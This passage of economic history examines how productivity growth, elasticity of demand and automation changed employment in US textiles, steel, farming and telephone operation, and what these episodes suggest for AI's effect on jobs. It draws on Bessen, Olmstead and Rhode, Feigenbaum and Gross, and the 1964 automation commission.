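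Bessen compared actual employment with what his model predicts from productivity and demand alone.

| Industry and year | Actual production workers | Predicted production workers |
|---|---|---|
| Textiles, 1950 | 350,000 | 336,000 |
| Textiles, 1995 | 120,000 | 134,000 |
| Textiles, 2011 | 16,000 | 98,000 |
| Steel, 1950 | 550,000 | 514,000 |
| Steel, 2011 | 100,000 | 153,000 |

Bessen's model accounts for 71 per cent of the textile jobs and 80 per cent of the steel jobs lost between 1950 and 2011. He attributes these shares to technology, by which he means productivity growth without enough new demand to offset it. The other losses were due to factors including trade, the recession after 2007 and perhaps changes in taste. In textiles, the model accounts for 88 per cent of the jobs lost from 1950 to 1995, but only 35 per cent of those lost from 1995 to 2011. The later share is less certain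 because it relies on a demand curve fitted to earlier years.

### Why income or relative productivity is not enough

Economists had two older explanations for the decline of manufacturing employment, and Bessen thinks both are incomplete. William Baumol argued in 1967 that when productivity grows faster in manufacturing than in services, manufacturing's share of employment falls under some conditions. Roughly, if people keep buying goods and services in similar proportions, the sector that needs less and less labour per unit employs a shrinking share of workers.

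Baumol's reasoning fits the late twentieth century but not the nineteenth. Output per worker in corn, oats and wheat rose by 2.3 to 2.6 per cent a year between the mid-nineteenth century and the early twentieth. In cotton textiles and steel it rose by about 3 per cent a year in the nineteenth century, which implies that employment in these industries should have fallen relative to farming. Instead, it grew rapidly while farming's share of workers fell. Bessen accepts that the shift from farms to factories also had causes outside any one industry, such as a surplus of farm labour.

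The other explanation concerns income. Ernst Engel, a nineteenth-century German statistician, found that richer households spend a smaller share of their budget on necessities. When income rises by 1 per cent, purchases of necessities rise by less than 1 per cent, which economists call an income elasticity below one. This could explain why textile employment fell after 1950. But cloth was no less necessary in the nineteenth century, when purchases of it grew much faster than incomes.

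In Kiminori Matsuyama's more flexible version, from 2002, people buy goods in order of priority and move on to the next as their incomes rise, so an industry can grow and then stop growing. Bessen objects that consumption of each good took off after a particular invention cut its cost, not when consumers had finished stocking up on the previous good. He also points out that prices changed far more than incomes. Between 1810 and 2011, real income per head in the United States rose thirtyfold, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than eight-hundredfold and the price of cloth, after inflation, fell to about a thousandth of its earlier level. Income still matters in Bessen's model, but falling prices account for most of the change in demand.

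### What carries over to AI

The equation for jobs applies only if people still do part of the work, since extra sales create no jobs if machines do all of it. Bessen expected AI, like earlier technology, to automate some tasks within most jobs rather than whole jobs. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, he found only one, elevator operator, that disappeared largely because of automation. Others disappeared because customers stopped wanting the service, as with boarding-house keepers, or because a new technology made it obsolete, as with telegraph operators. He wrote this when AI failed badly at many tasks people could do, and he limited the argument to the next ten or twenty years. After that, he thought, AI might fully replace people in many more occupations, and markets that were then growing, such as finance and health care, might become saturated as textiles had.

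The model also covers only one industry at a time. Workers who lose jobs in a saturated industry may find work elsewhere, and growth in one industry may shrink another. American production of carriages and other light horse-drawn vehicles fell from 538,000 in 1914 to 34,000 in 1921, and the rise in car employment does not account for the jobs carriage makers lost. Bessen expected many workers to change occupations, with periods of unemployment and retraining, even if total employment held up.

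Bessen used data on computers to test the model's prediction that, if people already have most of the manufactured goods they want but still have large unmet needs for other things, computers should be worse for jobs in manufacturing than in other industries. Across 227 industries between 1984 and 2007, computer use was associated with job growth about 1 percentage point a year faster outside manufacturing and about 3 points slower within it. The gain outside manufacturing could be chance, but the gap between the two groups is more reliable. When Bessen controlled for fixed differences between industries, computer use was associated with slower job growth in both groups, though the effect outside manufacturing could again be zero. He also assumed that demand for manufactured goods was less elastic and did not measure it.

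Direct estimates of the elasticity of demand are still scarce for industries that use AI. The argument also depends on AI lowering prices. *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) finds lower purchaser prices in American industries that use AI more intensively, and links part of the difference to lower labour and materials costs. However, producer prices have risen faster since late 2022 in industries where AI could do more of the work, so it is not yet clear that AI is making most products cheaper.

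Software has the most usable numbers. In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (2026), Bessen puts recent growth in American software output at about 9.3 per cent a year and growth in output per developer at 6.0 per cent. Dividing output growth by productivity growth gives a crude elasticity of demand of about 1.5, if prices fell as fast as productivity rose and nothing else increased demand. New products and rising incomes probably also increased demand, so the true elasticity may be lower. Bessen warns that demand for software could become saturated, as demand for cloth did, and that jobs are at greater risk in occupations where demand is less elastic.

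An elasticity of 1.5 would be enough to add jobs in Bessen's model, but it may not be enough if AI can also fill the new posts. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which firms can hire either people or AI workers. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points with an elasticity of 1.5, but by less than one point with an elasticity of 4 or 8, because firms expand enough to take on AI without replacing existing employees. At every elasticity, AI ends up doing about a third of the work, so the total amount of work has to grow by half to keep the same number of people employed. These results come from the simulation's assumptions rather than from observed firms, but they show why the threshold of one depends on people doing the additional work.

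In the low-elasticity case, reduced hiring eliminates more jobs than dismissals do. Real firms have shown a similar pattern. Raymond and Dillon (2026) estimate in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* that adopting an AI coding assistant cut large firms' quarterly technical hiring by 29 per cent without raising departures.

Other recent work adds conditions to Bessen's. Optimists about AI often cite the Jevons paradox, William Stanley Jevons's 1865 observation that using a fuel more efficiently can increase total consumption. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that the same logic helps an occupation only if demand for its output is price-elastic and technology cannot easily replace the workers. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, also looks at how many different tasks a job contains,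 and concludes that people should worry more about trucking and warehousing. In 2019, Bessen had named drivers and warehouse workers as the people whose jobs AI might soon automate completely. To track such changes, Imas has called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect more real-time economic data, according to the magazine The Argument.

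## How farm workers left the land, 1850 to 1970

Cheaper cloth attracted so many new buyers that American mills kept hiring for about a century. Cheaper food attracted few new buyers, because most people already ate nearly as much as they wanted. Higher incomes helped farmers only a little more than lower prices did, because households spend a smaller share of their budget on necessities, especially food, as they get richer. Economists call this pattern Engel's law, after Ernst Engel, who found it.

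Federico (2005), in *Not guilty?*, roughly assumes that people in Western Europe and the countries its emigrants settled buy 0.6 per cent more farm produce when their income rises by 1 per cent, and 0.3 per cent more when the price of that produce falls by 1 per cent. For wheat alone, he assumes increases of 0.2 and 0.1 per cent.

If output per worker rises by 1 per cent in every industry, incomes rise by 1 per cent and farm prices keep pace with other prices. People then buy 0.6 per cent more farm produce, so farms need about 0.4 per cent fewer workers to supply the same population. If output per worker then rises by another 1 per cent in farming alone, food gets cheaper, but people buy only 0.3 per cent more of it, so farms need another 0.7 per cent fewer workers.

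This pressure steadily reduced farming's share of American jobs. The number of farm workers still rose until about 1910, because the population quadrupled between 1850 and 1910 and foreign customers bought much of the wheat and cotton.

### The reaper and the tractor

In the early nineteenth century, farm workers cut wheat with hand tools and beat out the grain with flails. Cyrus McCormick patented a horse-drawn reaper in 1834, and Midwestern farmers began buying reapers in large numbers in the 1850s. In the 1860s farmers began threshing with steam engines, which raised threshing productivity more than a hundredfold. Deming and colleagues note, however, that the engines took another half-century to spread.

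These machines arrived while settlers were still ploughing new land in the West. A family with a reaper could harvest more acres, so machinery and farm employment grew together. Harvested area stopped growing around 1920, just as tractors were becoming useful.

The first petrol tractors, in the 1900s, were huge and could not work among growing plants. Olmstead and Rhode (2001) trace the improvements in *Reshaping the Landscape*. Henry Ford began mass-producing a small tractor in 1917. The McCormick-Deering Farmall of 1924 could weed between rows of growing crops, one of the main jobs that had still needed horses. Makers added rubber tyres in 1932, and within six years 95 per cent of new tractors had them.

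The Department of Agriculture estimated that by 1944 tractors were saving 940 million hours of field work a year and another 760 million hours of looking after animals. Olmstead and Rhode extend the estimate to 1960 and put the saving at 3.4 billion hours a year or more. That is the work of about 1.7 million people, equal to 27 per cent of the fall in farm employment since 1910. The figure is a minimum because, for the years after 1944, it excludes labour saved by the harvesting machines that tractors pulled or powered.

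The tractor also increased the supply of food by replacing horses and mules. A farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year, and in 1915 feeding American horses and mules, in towns as well as on farms, took 93 million acres. By 1960 it took 5 million. Farmers used the freed land to grow food and fibre for people. Demand for these was growing slowly, and Olmstead and Rhode think the extra supply almost surely lowered farm prices.

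### Children who left and adults who had to

The average farm had about two workers from 1910 to 1960, so farming lost workers mainly by losing farms. Olmstead and Rhode calculate that without the tractor there would have been at least 956,000 more farms in 1960. Some farms ended when an owner whose children had already taken jobs in town retired and a neighbour bought the land. Others ended when a bank foreclosed or a landlord evicted a tenant.

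Olmstead and Rhode's figures imply that farm employment fell from about 13.4 million in 1910 to 7.1 million in 1960, or 1.3 per cent a year. If people work for about 45 years, a little over 2 per cent of a workforce retires each year. So, by this rough calculation, farming could have shrunk this much over the half-century as a whole without anyone leaving in mid-career, provided that enough farmers' children found other work.

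But the decline was uneven. Between 1945 and 1950, hours of farm work fell by 4 per cent a year, too fast for retirement alone to explain. Debt also forced people out well before most farms had a tractor. Farmers had borrowed heavily to buy land in the boom after the First World War, and Federico reports that the foreclosure rate rose from about 3 farms per thousand before 1920 to nearly 18 in the late 1920s.

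### Black workers and the cotton South

Few black farmers in the cotton South owned their land. Many were sharecroppers, who worked a landlord's fields in return for part of the crop. To keep them, planters used laws against hiring away another planter's workers, and some offered protection from white violence while also threatening violence themselves. Replacing mules with tractors cut the labour of planting and cultivating cotton by about 30 per cent, but Southern planters bought few tractors, partly because they needed everyone for the harvest. They therefore kept families on yearly contracts whether or not a tractor did the ploughing.

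In 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. Planters in effect controlled many of the refugee camps, where guards forced black men to work and beat some who tried to leave. Many families never went back to the plantations. The Chicago Defender, a black newspaper also read in the South, reported the abuses and listed jobs in northern cities.

Hornbeck and Naidu (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, used the 1927 Mississippi flood to study what happens to farming when workers leave. They compared 163 counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee from 1900 to 1970 according to how much of each county had flooded. From 1920 to 1930, the black share of the population fell by about 14 per cent in flooded counties relative to dry ones in the same state, and did not recover. Matching people across two censuses, they found that black residents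 of flooded counties were 13.9 percentage points more likely to have left the county and 6.8 points more likely to have left the South. White residents were no more likely to leave, and some white workers moved in.

Planters who had lost workers then mechanised. By 1940 farm equipment was worth substantially more in flooded counties than in dry ones, and farms there grew larger over the following decades. Counties beside other southern rivers, which had not flooded, changed little by comparison. Tractors were still rare in the region in the 1930s, and later differences between the counties may have other causes, but the early differences suggest that losing workers led planters to mechanise. Land values did not jump in the flooded counties, so planters apparently did not expect to profit from the change, which helps explain why they had tried to stop people leaving.

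In the 1930s many landowners pushed workers off the land. Neil Fligstein, in *The Transformation of Southern Agriculture and the Migration of Blacks and Whites*, traces this to federal subsidies for farmers who grew less cotton. Large owners took the payments, planted less cotton, bought tractors and got rid of their tenants.

People went on picking cotton by hand for longer. One person needed about six days to pick a bale, according to *Modern business geography*, a textbook from when people still picked the entire crop. The machines of the 1940s could do it in little more than an hour. Time's *Cotton Milestone* describes the first commercial crop that machines handled from planting to baling, on 28 acres near Clarksdale, Mississippi. International Harvester began commercial production of pickers in 1948. According to Living History Farm's *Cotton Harvesting*, machines harvested 96 per cent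 of the crop by the late 1960s, and the labour needed for an acre had fallen from 125 hours to 25.

Economists disagree about whether machines displaced the hand pickers or replaced workers who had already left. *Better Opportunities or Worse?* (Grove and Heinicke, 2003) describes two earlier studies that supported the second explanation. Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev attributed 79 per cent of the decline in hand picking to higher factory wages and 21 per cent to machines, and Donald Holley later put the shares at 60 and 40 per cent. Planters tended to agree, and several told investigators in 1954 that machines had not displaced a single family on their land. But Mae Bertha Carter, who grew up in the cotton fields, remembered that when the mechanical pickers arrived, "we was told to leave the farm."

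The piece rate for picking cotton fell by 31 per cent after inflation between 1949 and 1964, about twice as much as the price of cotton. Growers should have had to pay more if factories had been drawing pickers away. Grove and Heinicke estimate that the supply of pickers and the demand for them both fell in twelve states, but demand fell more, mainly because of mechanisation and federal limits on cotton acreage. In 1958 alone, the federal Soil Bank scheme paid growers to take 4.9 million acres out of cotton, equal to 29 per cent of the area planted two years earlier. The fall in the piece rate probably overstates the loss in hourly pay, since cotton yields rose by 81 per cent and a picker could gather more in an hour. Even so, the fall is hard to reconcile with a general shortage of workers.

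Black southerners had been moving north since the 1910s, and the largest wave came between 1940 and 1970. Those who found steady work in construction or manufacturing earned more than cotton workers did, and they escaped the South's segregation laws. But as migrants arrived, racial segregation in northern cities increased, and the gap between black and white unemployment widened. People with more schooling were more likely to leave the South, so many of the workers displaced by machines probably stayed there in poverty. Consumers and cotton growers gained substantially from mechanisation. The federal government subsidised it, but proposals to retrain or relocate the displaced workers failed. The government did later help workers who lost their jobs to imports.

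### Which sectors took the workers in

Between 1850 and 1920, farming's share of American workers fell by 37 percentage points. Industry gained 17 of these points and services gained 20. From 1920 to 1967, farming's share fell by another 22 points. Services gained all of them, because industry's share was about the same in 1967 as in 1920.

People who left farms could take manual jobs while other families' children moved into offices. Deming and colleagues find that manual occupations, including factory work, construction and transport, made up about 40 per cent of jobs from 1880 to 1960. The workforce was growing, so the number of these jobs grew too. After 1960 the manual share began to fall by about 4 percentage points a decade, so the last people to leave the cotton fields reached the cities as the jobs earlier migrants had taken were becoming scarcer.

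### Why the movement stalled in the early 1930s

The farm share of the American population fell from 29.9 per cent in 1920 to 24.8 per cent in 1929, but only to 23.4 per cent by 1940. By Federico's figures, more people moved to farms than left them between April 1931 and April 1933, 3.7 million against about 3.0 million.

In *Sectoral Imbalances and Long Run Crises*, Delli Gatti, Gallegati, Greenwald, Stiglitz and colleagues (2012) argue that this slowdown explains much of the Great Depression, and they see a parallel with manufacturing in the slump after 2008. In their model, workers who move from a farm to a factory job must pay for transport, housing, retraining and the search for work. When they can pay, a rise in farm productivity makes everyone better off, because food gets cheaper, surplus workers leave for better-paid jobs, and the wages of those who stay hold up.

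When farm workers can't afford to move, they stay and produce more food than buyers want. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.3, farmers must cut prices by about 27 per cent to sell 10 per cent more food, which leaves them with 20 per cent less income. They then buy fewer factory goods, factories dismiss workers, and there are even fewer city jobs for people thinking of moving.

Farm income before expenses fell from $13.9 billion in 1929 to $6.4 billion in 1932, a loss equal to 13 per cent of that year's national output. Farmers also had most of their savings in land and equipment that had lost much of its value, so many could not afford to move. Cheap food left city households with more to spend, but Delli Gatti and colleagues argue that these households raised their spending slowly because they were unsure how long low prices would last, while poor and indebted farmers had to cut theirs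 at once.

This account is weakest in its starting point, a surge in farm productivity. Federico finds no sign of general overproduction in the 1920s. By most measures, American farm prices had returned to their pre-war level relative to other prices by the end of the decade. Between 1929 and 1937, farm output per unit of labour, land and capital combined grew by only 0.8 per cent a year, the slowest rate of any main sector.

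The timing does not fit well either. Delli Gatti and colleagues date the steep fall in farm prices to August 1929, before the stock market crash. Hausman, Rhode and Wieland (2020), in *Farm Product Prices, Redistribution, and the Early U.S. Great Depression*, find that rapid declines began only in early 1930, after industrial production had peaked in July 1929 and started to fall quickly in the autumn. The price of wheat was the same in the third and fourth quarters of 1929, then fell 13 per cent in the first quarter of 1930. The three economists conclude that the downturn caused farm prices to fall, which then made the downturn worse. Car sales dropped most in the states that grew crops, and they attribute 10 to 30 per cent of the first year's fall in output to the loss of farm income.

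In the best-known monetary explanation of the Depression, Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued in 1963 that bank panics from October 1930 onwards shrank the money supply and that the Federal Reserve failed to prevent it. Their argument cannot easily explain the Depression's first year. Between July 1929 and October 1930, industrial production fell by 27 per cent, even though interest rates fell and the money supply, adjusted for inflation, grew by 3.2 per cent. The monetary and farm explanations overlap, because two-thirds of the banks that failed from 1930 to 1932 were in places with fewer than 2,500 people. Federico accepts that farm debts ruined many rural banks but finds little evidence that their failures set off the national panic.

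The strongest evidence for the monetary explanation of the Depression comes from the recovery. The devaluation of the dollar in 1933 immediately raised the prices of crops that America exported. *Recovery from the Great Depression* (2017) shows that car sales grew faster in the areas that gained most from these higher prices. Industrial production rose by 57 per cent between March and July. By 1937 national output was back at its 1929 level. Net migration off farms had resumed by then, but only at its 1920s pace of about 640,000 people a year, by Federico's figures. Output therefore recovered without any unusual shift of workers out of agriculture.

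Jobs took longer to recover. Unemployment, which had reached 25 per cent in 1933, was still about 10 per cent in 1941. Most likely, people stayed on farms or went back to them in the early 1930s because the cities had no work, and their poverty then deepened a slump that had begun elsewhere. Delli Gatti and colleagues are more convincing on how the movement off farms later sped up. The Second World War took workers off farms into the armed forces and munitions plants, and afterwards the GI Bill paid for veterans' education and training. Between 1942 and 1944, a net 6.4 million people left farms, about as many as would have left in ten years at the pace of the 1920s.

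## How services became the main employer, 1920 to 1980

Services provided 38 per cent of American jobs in 1920 and 66 per cent in 1979. Around 1930 and again in the early 1960s, many people feared that machines were removing jobs faster than the economy could replace them. Both times, employment later reached new highs, and most of the added jobs were in services.

### Keynes and technological unemployment

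The British economist John Maynard Keynes popularised the usual name for this fear, "technological unemployment". In *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (1930), he described it as what happens when ways of saving labour outrun "the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". He called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" and thought the slump that had just begun was hiding a longer trend towards plenty. He wrote that within his readers' lifetimes, farms, mines and factories might need only a quarter of the effort they were then using. In a hundred years, people might be four to eight times as well off and share the remaining work by each working fifteen hours a week.

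American unemployment reached 25 per cent in 1933, chiefly because spending had collapsed, but by 1953 it was 2.9 per cent. Keynes's guess that a quarter of the effort would be enough was close for farming but too early for manufacturing. The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), put productivity growth after the Second World War at 5.7 per cent a year on American farms and 2.6 per cent in factories. At those rates, output per worker quadruples in about 25 years on farms and 54 years in factories.

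Keynes's prediction of a fifteen-hour week was much less accurate. By the commission's figures, the average American worker worked 2,490 hours in 1929 and 1,999, or about 38 a week, in 1964. Part of the fall came from people choosing part-time work. At that percentage rate of decline, the week would reach fifteen hours in about 2114. People took much of the gain from higher productivity as income rather than shorter hours, and their spending kept other people at work.

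### The automation commission of 1964

Unemployment in the United States rose in each recession after the Korean War, and each recovery left it higher than the one before. Computers were starting to run assembly lines and do secretarial work, and McGee, in *Confronting Automation*, describes a growing "automation panic" in the press. Some people predicted that machines would eventually do all but a few jobs. In August 1964, with unemployment at 5.1 per cent, Congress set up a commission to study the next ten years. Its fourteen members included the union leader Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson Jr of IBM but, according to The New York Review of Books, only two economists.

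The commission concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". New machines largely determine which people lose their jobs and where. Total spending determines how many are out of work and for how long. To keep unemployment steady, output has to grow as fast as output per hour and the labour force put together, minus any fall in the hours each person works. For the decade after 1965 the commission expected output per hour to grow by about 2.8 per cent a year, the labour force by 1.9 per cent, and hours to fall by about 0.3 per cent. So output had to grow by

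2.8 + 1.9 − 0.3 = 4.4 per cent a year

just to stop unemployment rising. The American economy had seldom grown by more than 3.5 per cent a year for long.

The commission drew its evidence from the previous twelve years. Output grew by only 2.4 per cent a year from 1953 to 1960, and unemployment rose. After 1960 growth averaged slightly more than 4.5 per cent, helped by tax cuts, and unemployment fell from 5.6 to 4.1 per cent by the end of 1965. In 1965 unemployment fell from 7.6 to 5.9 per cent among workers with eight years of schooling or less, and from 1.5 to 1.4 per cent among college graduates. Extra spending should have done little for unskilled people if the new technology had made them unemployable. The commission compared the labour market to a queue, with the people employers find most attractive at the front. When demand rises, employers hire further down the queue.

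This is good evidence that weak spending caused the unemployment of the late 1950s, but weaker evidence about later technology. The commission did not try to look beyond ten years. Some of the demand came from the Vietnam War.

The commission intended its guaranteed minimum income for people who could not or should not work, and it wanted the government to offer public jobs to people employers did not hire. It did not expect a general shortage of work. Assuming 3 per cent unemployment, the official forecasters who worked for it projected that jobs would rise from 70.4 million in 1964 to 88.7 million in 1975, and that services would rise from 59 to 64 per cent of the total. The Bureau of Labor Statistics later counted 85.8 million people in work in 1975, a recession year when unemployment averaged 8.5 per cent. The projected share for services was about right, since the share in Urquhart's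 series rose from 60 per cent in 1967 to 66 per cent in 1979.

The commission was much less optimistic about some groups. Coal mining had lost 46 per cent of its jobs between 1947 and 1954, often in places with no other large employer. The commission wrote that too many of the people who had left farming since the war had "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto". It also calculated that if non-white workers kept only their 1964 share of each occupation, their unemployment rate in 1975 would be more than five times the national rate, because they held so few of the professional and office jobs that were growing fastest.

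### Why workers move to the sector that improves slowly

The commission said services grew because more workers turn to producing them as people satisfy their basic physical needs. William Baumol's 1967 argument, which Bessen found incomplete for the nineteenth century, divides the economy into a progressive sector, where new technology keeps raising output per worker, and a stagnant sector that uses only labour. His argument does not depend on any change in what people want.

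As factories become more productive, their wages rise, and barber shops have to pay more or lose their barbers to the factories. But a barber cuts no more hair in an hour than before, so haircuts get steadily more expensive compared with factory goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. If customers give up few haircuts when the price rises, a growing share of workers ends up cutting hair.

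*Structural change in a multi-sector model of growth* (Ngai and Pissarides, 2007) sets out a general model of growth with any number of sectors. Suppose there are only two sectors, goods and services, and output per worker doubles in goods but stays the same in services. Pay is equal in both because workers can move between them, so the price of goods relative to services halves.

How far buyers respond depends on *s*, the elasticity of substitution. This is the percentage by which people raise their purchases of goods relative to services when goods become 1 per cent cheaper relative to services. With a relative price half as high, the ratio of goods to services that people buy goes up by a factor of 2 to the power *s*. But each unit of goods needs only half as much labour. The ratio of jobs in goods to jobs in services therefore changes by a factor of 2 to the power *s*, divided by 2, which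 is 2 to the power (*s* − 1). In general,

jobs in goods ÷ jobs in services is proportional to (productivity in goods ÷ productivity in services)^(s − 1).

When *s* is below 1, the exponent is negative, so the share of jobs falls in the sector whose productivity rises faster. The table starts with 100 workers, 50 in each sector, who each produce one unit.

| Case | Goods workers | Service workers | Goods produced | Services produced |
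|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Goods productivity doubles, s = 0 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Goods productivity doubles, s = 0.5 | 41.4 | 58.6 | 82.8 | 58.6 |
| Goods productivity doubles, s = 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Goods productivity doubles, s = 2 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 33.3 |

When *s* is 0, people want goods and services in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Raising both equally means moving a third of the goods workers into services, which leaves the goods sector with a third of all jobs. When *s* is 0.5, people buy somewhat more of the cheaper goods, so fewer workers move and the goods sector keeps about 41 per cent of jobs. When *s* is 2, people switch to goods so readily that the sector gains workers. *Baumol's Climate Disease* (2023), a paper on climate damage and the shift to services, reports that studies consistently find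 *s* to be below 1, meaning that people do not readily substitute between goods and services.

Ngai and Pissarides show that the economy can grow at a steady rate while workers move between sectors. Baumol had thought that overall growth would slow towards zero as workers collected in the stagnant sector, but he left out capital, which they include. In their model, the workers who make consumer goods and services move towards the sector with the slowest productivity growth, while the share of workers who make machinery and buildings stays constant.

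The workers in every row of the table add up to 100 because Ngai and Pissarides set the sectors' shares of employment to sum to one. They also let workers move freely between sectors, so the model explains where the 17 people who leave the goods sector go when *s* is 0, but it cannot show that they all find work. In a real economy those 17 lose their pay first, and service firms will hire them only if someone is spending more on services. The commission used its arithmetic of growth to try to work out whether anyone would.

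### How much the productivity gap explains

In the years after the war, the gap in productivity growth between factories and services seems to have been too small to move many workers. The commission put growth in output per hour at 2.6 per cent a year in manufacturing and 2.5 per cent in the whole private economy outside farming. If those figures are right, the formula predicts almost no movement between manufacturing and private services for any *s* between 0 and 1. Industry's share of American jobs indeed fell by less than a point between 1952 and 1967. But the commission's figures leave out government, which was hiring fast, and the output of services is hard to measure.

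The gap between farming and the rest of the private economy was much larger, at about 3.2 percentage points a year. Even with *s* at 0, this gap would have reduced the ratio of farm workers to other workers by only about 3.2 per cent a year. By Urquhart's figures, the ratio fell by more than 5 per cent a year between 1952 and 1967, so something else was also moving people out of farming. Engel's law is the obvious candidate, since incomes were rising.

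### Richer households and paid housework

The rise in income can move workers into services even when productivity grows equally fast everywhere. Suppose output per worker and incomes all rise by 10 per cent, and relative prices don't change. Households that used to spend half their money on goods and half on services now buy 5 per cent more goods and 15 per cent more services. Of 100 workers, the goods sector now needs

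50 × 1.05 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 47.7,

and services need the other 52.3. The model of Ngai and Pissarides leaves this effect out, because it assumes that demand for everything rises in proportion to income. They accept that the two explanations can both be true, but they favour productivity for the shift from manufacturing to services. Among their evidence is a comparison of countries by Rodney Falvey and Norman Gemmell, who found that demand for services rises only about in line with income. On this view richer countries spend a larger share of their money on services mainly because services cost more there.

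Governments also buy services on people's behalf, using taxes that grow with incomes. The commission reported 7.2 million state and local government jobs in 1964 and projected 12.2 million for 1975. This increase of 5 million was the largest in its forecast and twice what it expected in manufacturing.

Service jobs also grow when paid workers take over housework. Official statistics count cooking, cleaning and childcare as employment only when they are paid. Suppose two neighbours each look after their own children. If one opens a nursery for both families and the other takes an office job, the service sector gains two jobs, but only the office job adds output, because the amount of childcare is unchanged.

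This kind of growth employs more women who had not been in paid work than dismissed farm or factory workers. That fits Urquhart's finding that services in the late 1970s drew more people from outside the workforce than from industry. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, cite figures showing that the share of working women outside farming who had white-collar jobs rose from about 20 per cent in 1900 to nearly 50 per cent in 1950.

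Work can also move from paid employees to customers. Self-service shops had customers fetch goods that assistants used to bring to the counter. The dial telephone let callers connect their own calls, which eliminated most jobs in telephone operation, one of the most common occupations for young American women.

### When dial telephones replaced the operators

In the early 1920s the telephone company AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and about half its workers were operators, who connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Nearly all operators were white, American-born women, and most were under 26. In 1920 about 4 per cent of young, white, American-born working women were operators. Up to 40 per cent of operators left each year, so perhaps 15 per cent of women in this group born around 1900 did the job at some point.

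AT&T mechanised its telephone exchanges mainly because its network was outgrowing its switchboards. Each new subscriber was another person everyone else could call, so the number of operators needed in large cities grew very quickly. With mechanical switching, dialling sent electrical pulses that moved equipment at the exchange until it reached the right line. Engineers spent two or three years preparing an exchange, then switched it over in a few minutes. In AT&T's system, 32 per cent of telephones had dials by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940. The last exchanges changed over in 1978.

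Cities switched at different times, which let Feigenbaum and Gross measure the effect on jobs. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, for example, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross dated the switches using company records and reports from over 26,000 newspaper pages. Their main sample has 2,845 cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 switched by 1940. Using census results from 1910 to 1940, they compared how each city changed from before its switch to after it with how cities of similar size that had not yet switched changed over the same period.

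In census data, the number of young women working as telephone operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent after a city switched to dial service. This immediately removed nearly 2 per cent of all the jobs that young, white, American-born women held there. Because so many operators left each year, several times as many women who would later have taken a first job as an operator also lost that opportunity.

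### What happened to the operators

Historians find it hard to follow women from one census to the next because most women changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross got round this by using family trees that people had built on FamilySearch, a genealogy website, and linked to census records. They traced 16,253 telephone operators from 1920 to 1930 and 11,220 from 1930 to 1940. They compared most of these operators with working women of similar age and family situation from the same neighbourhoods, both in cities that had switched to dial service and in cities that had not.

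Ten years later, operators whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be working as telephone operators than they would otherwise have been. Few had found another job in the telephone industry or at a company's private switchboard. Women who had been over 25 at the start lost most, as they were about 7 points less likely to have any job. That drop accounts for more than half of the women in this age group whom the machines displaced. Operators of all ages who were still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation, and their occupations paid about 5 per cent less on average, than without the switch. The census did not record wages until 1940, so these pay comparisons use the typical pay in each occupation and miss any pay cut within an occupation.

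These averages include many women who would have left work to marry anyway, so they understate the loss for women who had hoped to make a career of the job. A Women's Bureau survey published in 1933 followed 78 displaced operators. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had jobs elsewhere, in shops, offices, factories and restaurants. Many had been unemployed in between and earned less in their new jobs.

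### The jobs younger women found

Women who reached working age after the switch did much better. Feigenbaum and Gross found no change in the shares of young women who were working, in school or married. Their estimate makes it unlikely that employment fell by as much as the loss of operator jobs, though a smaller fall is possible. The table shows how the shares of young, white, American-born working women in different jobs changed after a switch, in percentage points.

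| Occupation | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operator | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Typist, stenographer or secretary | +0.49 | +0.55 |
| Restaurant worker | +1.20 | +0.44 |

Women in their early twenties moved into office jobs that paid about as well as the switchboard, and also into restaurant work. Teenagers went mostly into restaurant work, which paid less. The average pay of the occupations open to them fell by about 2 per cent. (The estimate for teenage typists and secretaries is too imprecise to rule out chance.)

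Several possible explanations for the new jobs do not fit the evidence. Lower telephone prices cannot explain them, because the company usually raised its charges after a switch. The time saved on calls was too small, at less than an hour and a half a year for each business telephone by Feigenbaum and Gross's estimate. The switch probably did not coincide with some other new technology, because the number of electricians, mechanics and lorry drivers did not jump at the same time. The young women did not push other groups out of office or restaurant work either. If more of them had simply sought work in these occupations, wages there should have fallen. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign of a fall, but their wage data are too rough to exclude one of up to 10 per cent.

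Feigenbaum and Gross favour reinstatement, the creation of new tasks for people, as the explanation. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries, typists or stenographers before. Doctors, for instance, could hire a stenographer to take notes on their patients, and "medical stenographer" became a job title in this period. The top five industries employed 63 per cent of the country's secretarial workers in 1910 and 46 per cent in 1940. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that employers may have wanted such workers all along but could not compete with the telephone company for them. Restaurant work did not spread into new industries in the same way, so its growth may be explained by an ordinary rise in demand, or by lower wages that do not show up in the data.

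This is some of the best evidence that an economy can replace the jobs a machine removes, because the machine took over one well-defined task on a known date. But it covers only about 2 per cent of one group's jobs, and office work was growing quickly everywhere. Typing and taking dictation also needed a person then, and AI can now do much of both. A comparison between cities cannot detect effects that all cities shared. The women affected also had more choices than most, since AT&T did not hire black operators until after 1940 and many other employers discriminated too.

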